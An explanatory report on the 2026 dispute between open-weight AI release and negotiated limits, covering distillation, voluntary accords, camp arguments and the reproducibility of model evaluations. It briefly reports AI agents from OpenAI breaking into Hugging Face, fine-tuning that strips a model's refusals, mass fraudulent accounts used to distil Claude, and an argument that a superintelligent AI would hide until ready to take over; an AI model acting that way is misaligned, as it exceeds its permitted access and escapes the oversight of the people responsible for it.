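# Open-weight release or negotiated limits on frontier AI: the dispute over reproducible evaluations and market concentration

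## What open-weight release and negotiated limits are

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A negotiated limit is a restriction on developing or releasing frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) that leading developers agree to among themselves or with governments. Both ideas are older than 2026, but that summer they became part of a single policy dispute in Washington. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restricting open-weight models. A few days earlier, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies had asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary, Fortune (2026) reported.

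The two requests are compatible in principle. Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the open-weights letter and then, in September, a White House accord on safety controls. Anthropic, the developer most closely associated with calls for limits, denies ever wanting a ban on open weights. In practice, limits are hard to apply to open-weight models because they can bind only someone who still controls the model, and the developer gives up that control on release.

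### Weights, and what a download gives

A language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a computer feeds the model text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its output. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, in *Two Loops* (2026), defines weights as the learned parameters that determine how a model processes information. The largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion of them. Once training ends, the weights are fixed, and the finished model is in effect a very large file. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model.

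Customers of a closed model, such as Claude or GPT, never receive that file and can use the model only through its developer's service or a licensed host. The customer sends a request over the internet, and the host's servers run the model and return an answer. The developer or its host can therefore log, screen or refuse the request, ban the account, swap in a new version of the model or switch the model off. Anthropic's Fable 5 went offline for 18 days in June 2026 under US export controls, according to aicentral in *The Undercut*, and its customers could only wait or go elsewhere.

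None of this applies to someone who downloads the weights. The model runs on the downloader's own machines, the developer receives no record of its use, and the copy stays the same unless the downloader changes it. Researchers can examine the calculations that produce an answer, whereas a customer usually sees only the answer. Downloaders can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on examples they choose. A hospital might fine-tune a model on clinical notes, but fine-tuning can also remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. The result can become a commercial product. The makers of the coding tool Cursor built their model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

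This is why safeguards are harder to keep in place after a release. Some safeguards, mainly trained refusals, are in the weights themselves, so they are included in the download, but fine-tuning can weaken them. Others, such as request filters, usage logs and account bans, operate outside the model and are not included. Both sides accept that safeguards are harder to maintain after release, but they disagree about what should follow from that. The signers of the letter that Microsoft published concede that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. Anthropic wrote in its reply that guardrails are very difficult to apply to open-weight models and that nobody can withdraw the weights once they are released.

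Many people who use open-weight models never download the weights. They pay a hosting company per request, much as they would for a closed model, and the host can log and filter what they send. They can still switch to another host or run the model on their own hardware.

### Open weights are not open source

*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who helped build one of the fully open model families, reserves the term "open source" for models released with their training data and code as well as their weights, so that others can replicate and study them. Companies often use the term more loosely, for any downloadable model. Pythia and OLMo meet Lambert's definition, while Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi are open-weight models. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between, since Nvidia publishes much, but not all, of the data behind them.

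The missing data matters for the dispute over safety testing because outsiders who have only the weights can find out what a model does but have a harder time finding out why. They don't know what the model learned from, including whether a given test's questions were in its training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Fully open models are the exception. Mozilla cites a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code together.

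Open weights also come with a licence, a contract about what the downloader may do. Some licences are permissive and require little more than keeping the notice attached, while others set conditions. Lambert lists revenue gates, such as the one in the licence for Moonshot's newer model Kimi K3, which requires companies selling access to the model to get a separate agreement above a threshold of $20 million. Llama's licence has rules on acceptable use, and Google's terms for its earlier Gemma models reserved a right to restrict use remotely. Much of this is untested in court, and licences only deter people who fear being sued, so they don't stop a criminal who has the file.

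### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model many prompts (tens of thousands, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns*), records the answers, and trains a second model to answer in the same way. This takes much less computing power than training from scratch because it builds on the training already done for the first model. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, which is uncontroversial. The dispute is over distilling a rival's closed model without permission. A report by two committees of the US House of Representatives alleges that Chinese developers did this through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios has accused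 Moonshot of building Kimi K3 this way, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, but Lichtenberg reports no proof. Anthropic estimates that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, but not past it. If this is right, keeping weights secret only partly protects a model's capabilities, because rivals can reproduce some of them by training on its answers.

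### Negotiated limits and their forms

A limit is negotiated if the developers it binds have agreed to it. The suspension of Fable 5 was not negotiated, since it came about under export controls. Other cases can be harder to classify. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 spent its first 13 days in what aicentral calls a government-coordinated preview, open to roughly 20 vetted organisations, and "coordinated" could mean anything from a voluntary arrangement to an order.

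Voluntary accords are the most public form of negotiated limit. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the main example from 2026, six companies agreed to run internal controls on their models, have internal teams and outside auditors check them, and put a board committee in charge. None of the terms listed in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* caps capability or delays a release, so the accord limits how companies work more than what they may build. It is not legally enforceable. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names Microsoft's Satya Nadella and AMD's Lisa Su among those who attended the White House meeting without signing.

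Under a testing agreement, a developer lets a government institute examine a model, usually before public release. The US AI Safety Institute announced such agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Agreeing to testing does not by itself commit the developer to hold back a model that tests badly, so it matters whether the developer has also promised to do that.

The most far-reaching limits are coordinated slowdowns, in which several developers hold back at the same time because holding back alone would put them at a disadvantage. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but each also gains by pressing on while the others wait. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a term Axios used in its headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier paper, describes a scheme in which a developer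 whose model fails an evaluation for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and other developers stop similar work. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought the leading companies should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

The 2026 versions vary in how much they ask for. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing the whole frontier, which they note do not exist yet (text reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They do not call for a slowdown as such. In a blunter letter of 4 September on the New York State Assembly website (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws call on the companies themselves to coordinate.

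The most detailed proposal is *We Must Pace the Frontier* by Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive. He wants every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators, outside testers with employee-like access to training as well as finished models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and governments would seek similar terms with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The other steps need partners, and some need government support for legal reasons. Amodei says pacing would not mean halting training or technical progress.

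All three forms share a gap. They bind those who agree to them, and no Chinese developer signed the White House accord.

### What makes an evaluation reproducible

An evaluation scores a model on a set of tasks. Developers rely on evaluations when they claim that a model is safe enough to release, and governments would rely on them to enforce almost any limit. An evaluation is reproducible if an outsider can repeat it and compare results, which requires access to the model, the tasks, the settings and the scoring method.

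Open weights make the model the easy part of an evaluation to reproduce, because two laboratories can test the identical file. A closed model may change or become unavailable between tests. Outsiders could not have repeated a test of Fable 5, for example, during the 18 days it was offline. A score for a closed model may also reflect more than one set of weights. Mozilla notes that the index scores it reports for Fable 5 and OpenAI's Sol belong to deployed systems with fallbacks.

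Once testers publish their questions, they tend to end up in training data, and a model trained on the answers will score too high. Testers therefore keep some questions secret, which is called a held-out test. This protects the result but prevents outsiders from repeating the test.

Settings include how long the model may reason, how many attempts it gets, and the harness, which is the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory and scores its answers. Two honest testers using different harnesses can get different scores from the same model. Anyone can reapply a fixed answer key, but some tests are scored by vote. Kimi K3 debuted at the top of a leaderboard for website code where, according to Mozilla, developers vote without knowing which model wrote what. Repeating that test would require new voters, who might disagree with the original ones.

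Publishing weights supplies only one of the four items, so a developer can release a model and still report scores that nobody else can reproduce. Embedded evaluators can see unreleased models and the training process, which downloaded weights don't reveal, but the public can't rerun their evaluations and must decide whether to trust the evaluators.

### The sequence of 2026

- **16 July:** Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3, which Lichtenberg ranks among the most capable models anywhere.
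- **24 July:** The open-weights letter appears with about 25 signers. Google and OpenAI join over the weekend, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports.
- **27 July:** Anthropic publishes its reply, having declined to sign.
- **28 July:** Employees of frontier companies publish "Pacing the Frontier"; Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, gives the number of signatures as 1,324.
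- **12 September:** Amodei publishes his essay.
- **29 September:** President Trump and executives of six companies sign the White House accord.
- **November:** Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes principles for legislation and reports that embedded evaluators have begun work at Anthropic.
- **20 November:** The chairmen of two House committees publish their report on Chinese open-weight models and urge a ban on Chinese models in federal systems.

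Two separate concerns started the dispute. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 prompted the open-weights letter, because a Chinese model so close to American frontier performance made restrictions on such models a real possibility. The House investigation had already begun by then. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) dates the investigation's first letters, to Airbnb and to Cursor's maker Anysphere, to April. The calls for pacing came from a worry about AI systems that speed up AI research, and Amodei also cited the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face. Because that incident began inside a closed developer and Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, each side had a recent example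 of what it feared in the other's approach.

Whether open release or negotiated limits is the better policy depends on three questions that evidence can at least partly answer. Can anyone with the model's weights check a developer's safety claims, or only testers to whom the developer gives access? How much risk does releasing a model add beyond what existing models, the internet and other tools already make possible? Who gains market power if the leading firms help write the limits, and who gains it if they don't and open-weight models spread freely?

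## What the two camps argued in 2026

Most of the public argument in 2026 came from companies, executives and commentators, and little of it rested on new research. Readers should consider what each author concedes and stands to gain, as well as what they claim.

### The letter of 24 July

The companies behind *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* were writing to policymakers in Washington, and Willison too reads their letter as an attempt to head off restrictions. They were not answering a proposal for a slowdown, because the employees' letter on pacing and Amodei's essay came later. On safety, the text that Microsoft published rests on four premises:

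1. Outsiders can examine an open-weight model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards for it.
2. Attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable capability.
3. Closed models can suffer breaches, misuse and failures that outsiders cannot detect, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.
4. Protections should respond to "real and demonstrated harms", and nobody should assume that closed systems are safer by default.

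The signers also argue that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies use a capable model without paying to train one, help customers avoid dependence on a single supplier, and spread competition from models to chips, cloud services and applications. They ask the government to widen access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation frameworks, and avoid premature restrictions. They want the law to target unlawful extraction from closed models without restricting distillation itself.

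Advocates of open weights concede that a developer loses control of a model on release. They also call the risks of open weights "real and distinct" and deny only that prohibition is the right response. These positions are consistent, but the loss of control makes it harder to defend their demand for demonstrated harm before regulation. If regulators wait until a model has caused harm, it will already be on other people's machines, and a new rule can stop its successors but not the model itself.

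The premise about outside examination comes from open-source software, where many programmers read the same code and repair it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that this reasoning mostly does not apply to weights. He has a point about repair. A programmer who finds a bug in source code can usually identify the faulty line and send out a correction, but weights have no readable lines, and correcting one copy does not change the others. The premise is stronger when applied to studying models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, says in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* that losing the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", because researchers can modify and study open weights more freely.

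The worry about single points of failure holds when a hospital depends on one closed model and the developer switches it off, because a local copy would help. It doesn't hold for misuse. A thief who stole a closed model's weights would have roughly what every downloader of an open-weight model already has, so the possibility of a breach is a weak reason to publish the weights.

### Krikorian, Zuckerberg and the Open Forum for AI

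In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026) disputes the claim that closed models are safer partly because their developers can cut off bad users. Krikorian, chief technology officer at Mozilla, which signed the July letter, argues that the power to revoke access comes from the contract between a developer and its customers, so it applies only to customers, and the people Amodei fears were never customers. Most developers publishing the strongest open weights are outside Washington's reach anyway, and Hugging Face already hosts two million open models.

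The point about Washington's reach is strong, because an American rule cannot recall a Chinese model. But bad actors do open accounts. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A developer can close such accounts once it spots them, though the number of exchanges suggests how much can get through first.

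Krikorian also argues that control of the harness matters more than which weights get released. The harness matters in products as well as in tests, since two developers can put different harnesses around the same open model and one can build a scam-call operation while the other builds a nurse-advice line. He advises developers to use open harnesses, store their data in portable formats and keep a second model ready in case they need to switch. This is sensible advice about market power, but it does less for safety because scammers write their own harnesses.

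In *The Future is for Everyone*, his 10 August essay for Meta, Mark Zuckerberg argues more generally that safety comes from a balance of power. He says that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they ought to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would work better than they do now. He thinks cybersecurity works the same way, and that defenders would get more out of the same models than criminals because they would have more computing power. He thinks the most dangerous course is for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. He opposes any policy that slows American releases, "even by a month", and defends distillation on the principle that people may learn from anything they can observe.

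The lawyer example works because the lawyers on each side of a lawsuit can answer each other. It is harder to see this happening with a virus, since a million people with excellent biology assistants do not automatically offset one person who releases a pathogen. Zuckerberg partly accepts this. He asks for "additional humility" about biological risk because history offers few precedents, and says the strategy should change if harmful examples begin to appear. Until then, he would regulate physical materials more than knowledge.

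His other concessions bring him closer to the advocates of limits than his tone suggests. He wants laboratories to give the government intermediate checkpoints, versions of a model saved partway through training, so that engineers can repair critical systems before the public gets the finished model. Meta's board will approve its safety criteria for releases, and he thinks an industry-wide version of that process would help. He also says his balance could fail, because a system that improved itself might get a hundred times more intelligence out of each gigawatt and outweigh everyone else combined. He hopes several laboratories would reach that stage together, and says they should "coordinate and adjust" at any sign of harmful behaviour. He too therefore relies on coordination among leading developers, but at a later stage than Amodei would. Platformer criticises the essay for turning safety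 into a question of who holds power, when the more worrying question is whether people can control the systems at all.

The Open Forum for AI, a group of universities and nonprofits led by Carnegie Mellon University, issued a statement in September calling for more investment and collaboration to develop open models faster. The Open Source Initiative, the group's policy lead, announced its support in *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026), a title that plays on Amodei's. It cites competition, local control and lower costs. These are good reasons to build open models, but they don't address Amodei's worry that AI research will speed up beyond anyone's ability to manage it.

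### Who asked for public tests

An obvious reply to the September calls for a slowdown would have been to demand tests that anyone can repeat instead of limits negotiated by the leading firms. No prominent advocate made that demand in those words, though someone else may have. The July signers came closest when they wrote that openness allows "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation" and asked for shared evaluation frameworks, but they listed testing as a benefit of open weights and did not propose it as a substitute for an agreement.

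A few less prominent authors went further:

- In April, an open letter from the security community by cablepull (2026), in *Stop the theater. Go to science*, asked laboratories to submit their claims of catastrophic risk to real external scrutiny. It also objected to giving the largest corporations first access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. This is perhaps the nearest thing to a demand for public tests, but it carries one author's authority and predates the September proposals by five months.
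- In July, Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, called for a research commons with frontier-scale computing power and access to the best models. Such a body could run independent tests that few universities can afford now.
- On the day that Amodei's essay appeared, Gold (2026), in *An open letter to Dario*, asked him to support a law requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. Outsiders could then test all of those models, but Gold recommends the law as a way to slow companies down.

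Advocates also disagree about how much reproducibility matters. Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* holds that most users can have lower costs and auditable models without full reproducibility. The title of Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) states the opposite view, at least for science. The open camp's premises can therefore support a case for reproducible evaluations in place of negotiated limits, but this is not yet the camp's common position.

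### Anthropic's reply

The critics don't form a single camp either, and few of them would accept all five of these claims:

1. Banning open-weight models would not stop the people most likely to misuse them (Amodei).
2. Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should go through mandatory safety testing before release (Amodei).
3. Broad access may help attackers more than defenders (Amodei).
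4. Nobody can make a dangerous capability safe once it is in published weights (Mowshowitz).
5. Open weights discourage investment at the frontier and lead towards AI provided by the state (Ball).

In the post Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei agrees with much of the open letter. He writes that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He says a ban on American businesses using them would protect American AI companies from competition without affecting bad actors. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has, and such a government might never publish them. His first two measures are therefore controls on chip sales and action against industrial-scale distillation.

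To address misuse, he proposes requiring developers to test their most capable models for cyber, biological and alignment risks. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He accepts that the scheme would have to be global to work and would need China's agreement. He thinks China could agree because it also has reason to fear biological weapons.

Amodei doubts that broad access favours defenders. It seems to him "at least as likely" that it helps attackers. In biology, for example, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence takes years even when it goes well, as it did with the American programme to develop Covid vaccines. He wants testing before release to settle such questions. Tests can show what a model is able to do, but not whether defenders will use it faster than attackers,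 which depends on hospitals, software companies and governments.

The two sides are closer on this point than their dispute suggests, since both want rules to be based on evidence. The July signers want evidence of harm that has happened, while Amodei wants evidence, before a model is released, of what it could do.

Amodei says less about what happens when an open-weight model fails a mandatory test. The developer can't rely on the filters and account checks of a closed service, so it has to change the weights or not publish them. Amodei mentions modular training, which Anthropic and the company AE Studio have researched, as a promising way to make open weights safer. If no such method works, a mandatory test would effectively ban publishing any model above a certain capability. Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that Anthropic supports open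 models that lack dangerous capabilities, but the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking capabilities within a year.

Some critics described the same implication more bluntly. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, charges in his headline that the company wants to ban everything that makes such models good. He argues that restrictions would hand the infrastructure of future software to whoever keeps publishing, currently Chinese developers. Brookings (2026) similarly warns that American rules penalising open weights would favour closed systems at home and cede leadership in open models to other countries. These objections show that an American test would have drawbacks and that a test confined to America would miss many of the models in question, which Amodei accepts. They do not show that a dangerous model would be safe to release.

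### Mowshowitz on capabilities that nobody can recall

Mowshowitz thinks open weights cannot be made safe, a question Amodei leaves to research. He argues that anyone can strip the restrictions out of a downloaded model, so a sufficiently advanced one will do whatever its user wants. He expects open models to match the capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos within a year. Because he rules out making those models safe, he thinks society would have to either fix enough software vulnerabilities in time or accept the damage. His conclusion depends on whether safeguards can survive deliberate attempts to remove them, which researchers can study by making such attempts.

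He also uses the argument from freedom against releasing dangerous models. Once they circulate, a government that wants to prevent disasters has to watch what people do with their computers. He thinks keeping such a model unreleased would have left everyone much freer.

To get the benefits of outside study, Mowshowitz points to a compromise that the researcher Neil Chowdhury and others have suggested. Developers could give researchers white-box access, which lets them inspect a model's internal calculations, without publishing the weights. The weights might still leak. Researchers would also depend on the developer again, which open-weight advocates object to, because the developer would presumably choose who gets access.

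Mowshowitz rejects the charge that calls for slowdowns and safety checks are attempts at regulatory capture, meaning rules that end up serving the firms they regulate. He says the proposals burden only the leading companies. That is a fair answer about direct burdens, but a rule can still favour the firms it burdens if they help to write it and can afford to comply when a growing rival cannot.

He too concedes that open models have turned out to be tolerable at higher capabilities than he once expected, and that someone who takes advanced AI seriously can favour open release up to some threshold. He suspects that most open-weight advocates do not believe AI will become much more capable than it is. If he is right, much of the dispute is about forecasts. Two people who agree on everything else can disagree about publishing weights because one expects better office software and the other expects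 AI that surpasses human virologists.

### Ball on investment and the state

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works at OpenAI, objects on different grounds. According to Stout, writing on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, Ball calls open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in developing frontier models, and predicts that a world dominated by open weights ends in "full AI communism". BuzzMachine's *AI Communism* quotes more of the passage, in which Ball explains that he means AI that the state provides as "digital public infrastructure" and says he has never met an open-weight advocate who did not eventually concede the point.

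Stout replies that cheap substitutes need not deter investment. Linux copied many functions of Windows and became the foundation of Android and much of cloud computing, while profits moved to applications, data and services. Free models pose little threat if customers keep paying for frontier ones, and if customers leave, they have decided that frontier models are not worth the extra price.

The last step overlooks what economists call the free-rider problem. A company that copies a model can charge less because it never paid for the research. Customers may switch to the copy even if the research was valuable, and if enough of them do, nobody may fund the next round. Ball's mechanism is therefore possible, and whether it is large enough to matter depends on how soon copies appear and how much the leading companies earn before then.

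Stout's argument about the state is stronger. Economists define a public good as something that one person can use without leaving less for others and from which nobody can be excluded. Private contributors routinely supply open-source software on those terms. The July signers also clearly imagine companies building, hosting and selling services around open models. State provision is possible, but Ball's experience of what advocates concede in conversation is weak evidence that it is likely.

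Gold and Ball both think that widespread open weights would slow progress at the frontier. Gold gives this as the reason to require them, and Ball as a reason to oppose them. But Ball is not hostile to open weights in every respect. He told Interconnects that he guessed Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War would be "profoundly good" for open-weight AI in the long run.

### Alexander's neutrality and Truthout's objection to both letters

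Alexander shares many of Mowshowitz's fears about advanced AI but declines to campaign against open weights. He thinks they could determine whether people enter the age of AI as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". He also doubts open weights can last, and advises saying so honestly and waiting.

Alexander argues that governments dislike preparing for disasters and overreact after them, so campaigners should use their influence in advance only where waiting for the first small disaster would be too late. He places a takeover by a superintelligent AI in that category, because a competent adversary would hide until it was ready. He excludes hacking because criminals would do billions of dollars of damage and governments would then act. With more hesitation, he puts bioterrorism in the same class as hacking. Most bioterrorists have been bad at it, and AI should make them twice as effective before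 it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack should come first. He also relies on closed models staying about six months ahead, which would give their developers time to warn everyone else.

Alexander himself raises the best objection, that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so quickly, that there might be no attempted attack between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. A ban after the first disaster would also leave the responsible model in circulation. His plan can tolerate that if the model is only moderately dangerous, but it works badly if one release is far more dangerous than the previous one.

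From the left, Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* argues that the open-weights letter and the employees' letter on pacing both assume that AI development will continue, public institutions will pay for and adopt it, and private companies will own it. Open weights would spread AI through the economy, while managed pacing could make the few frontier companies indispensable in defining the dangers and writing the rules. Downloading a model does not give anyone a say over data centres, working conditions or how a government uses the system. Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which lead the markets for AI chips and cloud computing, all signed the July letter.

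This weakens the signers' claim that open weights keep power dispersed, since a market can have many models but few suppliers of the machines that run them. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that customers gain when they can change model providers. Truthout also accepts the safety critics' point that nobody can retrieve or patch every copy of a released model, so it only partly supports either side.

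### What the speakers stand to gain

NDTV's *The Great AI Rift* sets out the main commercial interests. Nvidia sells most of the chips that downloaded models run on, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that free AI "should be great for chips". Meta earns its money from advertising, so giving away weights costs it little and undercuts rivals who charge for access. OpenAI and Anthropic sell that access, so publishing their best weights would give away their product.

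Economists call the strategy of Nvidia and Meta commoditizing a complement. A company gains when products that customers use alongside its own become cheap, as a hotel gains from cheap flights. Mowshowitz applies the phrase to the letter's signers in general and repeats a joke that Huang's new belief in openness should extend to CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary software. The list of signatories that Microsoft published partly supports his view. It includes chipmakers, cloud companies, firms that host open models for a fee, and investors such as Andreessen Horowitz, but also the Linux Foundation and the research group EleutherAI, which have no comparable product to sell.

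Meta's openness has varied with its circumstances. It released Llama's weights, launched the closed model Muse Spark in April, and then released the open-weight Muse Glimmer on the day Zuckerberg published his essay (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). PPC Land notes that the 6,500-word essay doesn't mention advertising.

On the other side, Axios notes that closed laboratories stand to benefit from more scrutiny of open models. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, has accused Anthropic of lobbying to hobble Chinese competitors, which Amodei denies. The Washington Examiner's *The real AI doomsday scenario?* adds that Anthropic is seeking a stock-market valuation near $1 trillion. OpenAI, Ball's employer, also sells closed models, but it signed the letter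 defending their open rivals. Mowshowitz explains the signature by saying that OpenAI gave up nothing.

A speaker's commercial interest does not refute their argument. Nvidia's profits explain why Huang promotes the letter, but they have no bearing on whether defenders need capable models. Anthropic would gain if open models stayed weak, but whether a pathogen is easier to spread than to stop depends on biology. Dismissing everyone with a commercial interest would also exclude nearly everyone on both sides who has trained a frontier model.

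Krikorian's version of the suspicion shows how easily it can mislead. He observes that the loudest safety arguments came around the time models became cheap, though he says this doesn't prove a conspiracy. But in the same article, he dates Amodei's warning to Congress about open-source AI to three years earlier.

A speaker's interests matter when a claim rests on the speaker's word. If a laboratory reports that its unreleased model is dangerous, or safe, and nobody else can test it, the laboratory's stake in the claim is a good reason to want an independent check. For the same reason, statements against the speaker's interest deserve extra weight. Amodei admitted that a ban would shield companies like his from competition, and the July signers admitted that nobody controls a model after release.

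### Which claims evidence can test

Several of the premises are factual, even though their authors present them as principles. Each of these would look different if the right measurements came out the other way:

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Outsiders find and fix weaknesses in open models | Flaws that independent researchers find in open and closed models, and how many users receive the fix |
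| Access helps defenders at least as much as attackers | Records of attacks and repairs; trials that give both sides the same model |
| Nobody can make dangerous open weights safe | Attempts to remove safeguards from released models, with the cost of each |
| Closed developers have time to warn and prepare | The delay before open models match closed ones |
| Open weights discourage frontier investment | Spending and revenue at leading developers after strong open releases |
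| Open weights disperse market power | Market shares in models, hosting, cloud computing and chips |

Other premises are value judgments. The demand that restrictions wait for demonstrated harm depends on whether it is worse to restrict a harmless model or to release a dangerous one. Evidence about the size of the harm can make one answer more attractive, but two people with the same evidence may still choose differently. Measurement also cannot settle how much security a person should give up to own his AI outright, or whether a slower frontier is a benefit, as Gold thinks, or a loss, as Ball does. Truthout's question of who ought to own AI also depends on values.

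Forecasts are the hardest claims to classify. Zuckerberg's prediction that many superintelligences will balance one another is a factual claim about systems that don't exist yet. So is Alexander's expectation that a small disaster will come before a large one, and he would be proved wrong only if the large one came first.

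## Studies of who can check a model evaluation

The July signers wrote that openness allows "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation". In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) ask which conclusions a scientist can safely draw from tests of open and closed models. They find that open weights are enough to measure what a model does and compare it with other models. A closed model would be enough only if its provider gave certain guarantees, and the researchers know of no provider that does.

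They make an exception for results that anyone can verify directly. If a closed model writes a correct proof, mathematicians can check it whether or not the model would write it again. But most safety claims, such as that a model refuses dangerous requests or can't carry out a cyberattack, are about what the model will do next time, so a single observation proves little.

### Repeating a test on downloaded weights

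Suppose a developer reports that its open-weight model answers 60% of a set of questions correctly, and a university wants to check. The university would go through roughly these steps:

1. Download the weights and compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. If it matches the developer's hash, both have the same model.
2. Run the model with the same software, on similar chips and at the same numerical precision.
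3. Load the same questions and the same harness, so that the model receives identical text.
4. Apply the same decoding settings, the rules for turning the model's calculations into words.
5. Mark the answers with the same key or scoring program.

If the university gets 52%, it can change one of these items at a time until it finds the cause. Open weights make the first step possible and give the university control over the second. For the others, the university depends on what the developer has published about its test.

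Decoding matters because a language model only calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Separate software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The software can pick the most probable token every time, but it usually draws at random, weighted by probability, so two runs of the same model file can give different answers. Michaelov and colleagues note that the choice of decoding method substantially affects the text, and that developers of closed models generally don't say which one they use.

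Hardware has a subtler effect. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so two chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different totals. If two tokens are almost equally probable, that difference can change which one is more probable, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word. Many users also quantize a model, storing each weight with fewer digits to save memory. This changes the calculations more than a difference in chips does. Michaelov and colleagues count hardware, software versions and quantization among the substantial sources of irreproducible results, and advise researchers to report all three and publish their code.

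Scores can vary even when a program calculates them. *LLM-FACETS* (2026), a paper on evaluating the transparency of language models, gives the example of BLEU, a common score for machine translation that counts how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference text. BLEU scores from different publications aren't comparable, because their programs split text into words and handle capital letters differently. The problem grows when a second language model marks the answers, since anyone repeating the test then needs that model too.

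People who rent an open-weight model from a hosting company never see the we, file itself, so they have to rely on the host's statement of which model it is running. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), a study of how reliably language models mark other models' answers, provides hashes for its own questions and code but states that the hashes of the weights the services ran are unverified. A host could run a more heavily quantized copy under the same name, and the customer might notice only that the scores had dropped.

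### How far two honest scores can differ

Even careful testers get different numbers by chance. Suppose a model would answer exactly 60% of a very large pool of questions correctly, and two teams each draw 200 questions from it at random. The standard error of each team's score, roughly the typical size of a chance deviation, is:

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 3.5 percentage points

The standard error of the gap between two independent scores is √2 times that of either score, or about 4.9 points, and 95% of gaps fall within 1.96 standard errors, or 9.6 points. One team could report 55% and the other 64% without either making a mistake. To halve that margin, each team would need four times as many questions, or 800, because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions.

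If both teams use the same 200 published questions and the same weights, neither can draw easier questions, so any gap between their scores must come from the harness, the settings (including the hardware and scoring) or the random sampling of answers. The effect of random sampling is often modest. Suppose the model always answers 100 of the questions correctly, always gets 60 wrong, and gets each of the other 40 right half the time. Its expected score is still 60%, but only those 40 answers can change between runs, and 95% of gaps between two runs will be within about 4.4 points. If each team averages ten runs, the margin falls to about 1.4 points. A gap of 8 points would then be a strong sign that the teams had set up the test differently, and they could find out how.

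With a closed model, another possible explanation would be that the provider changed something between the two tests, and the teams usually couldn't rule that out.

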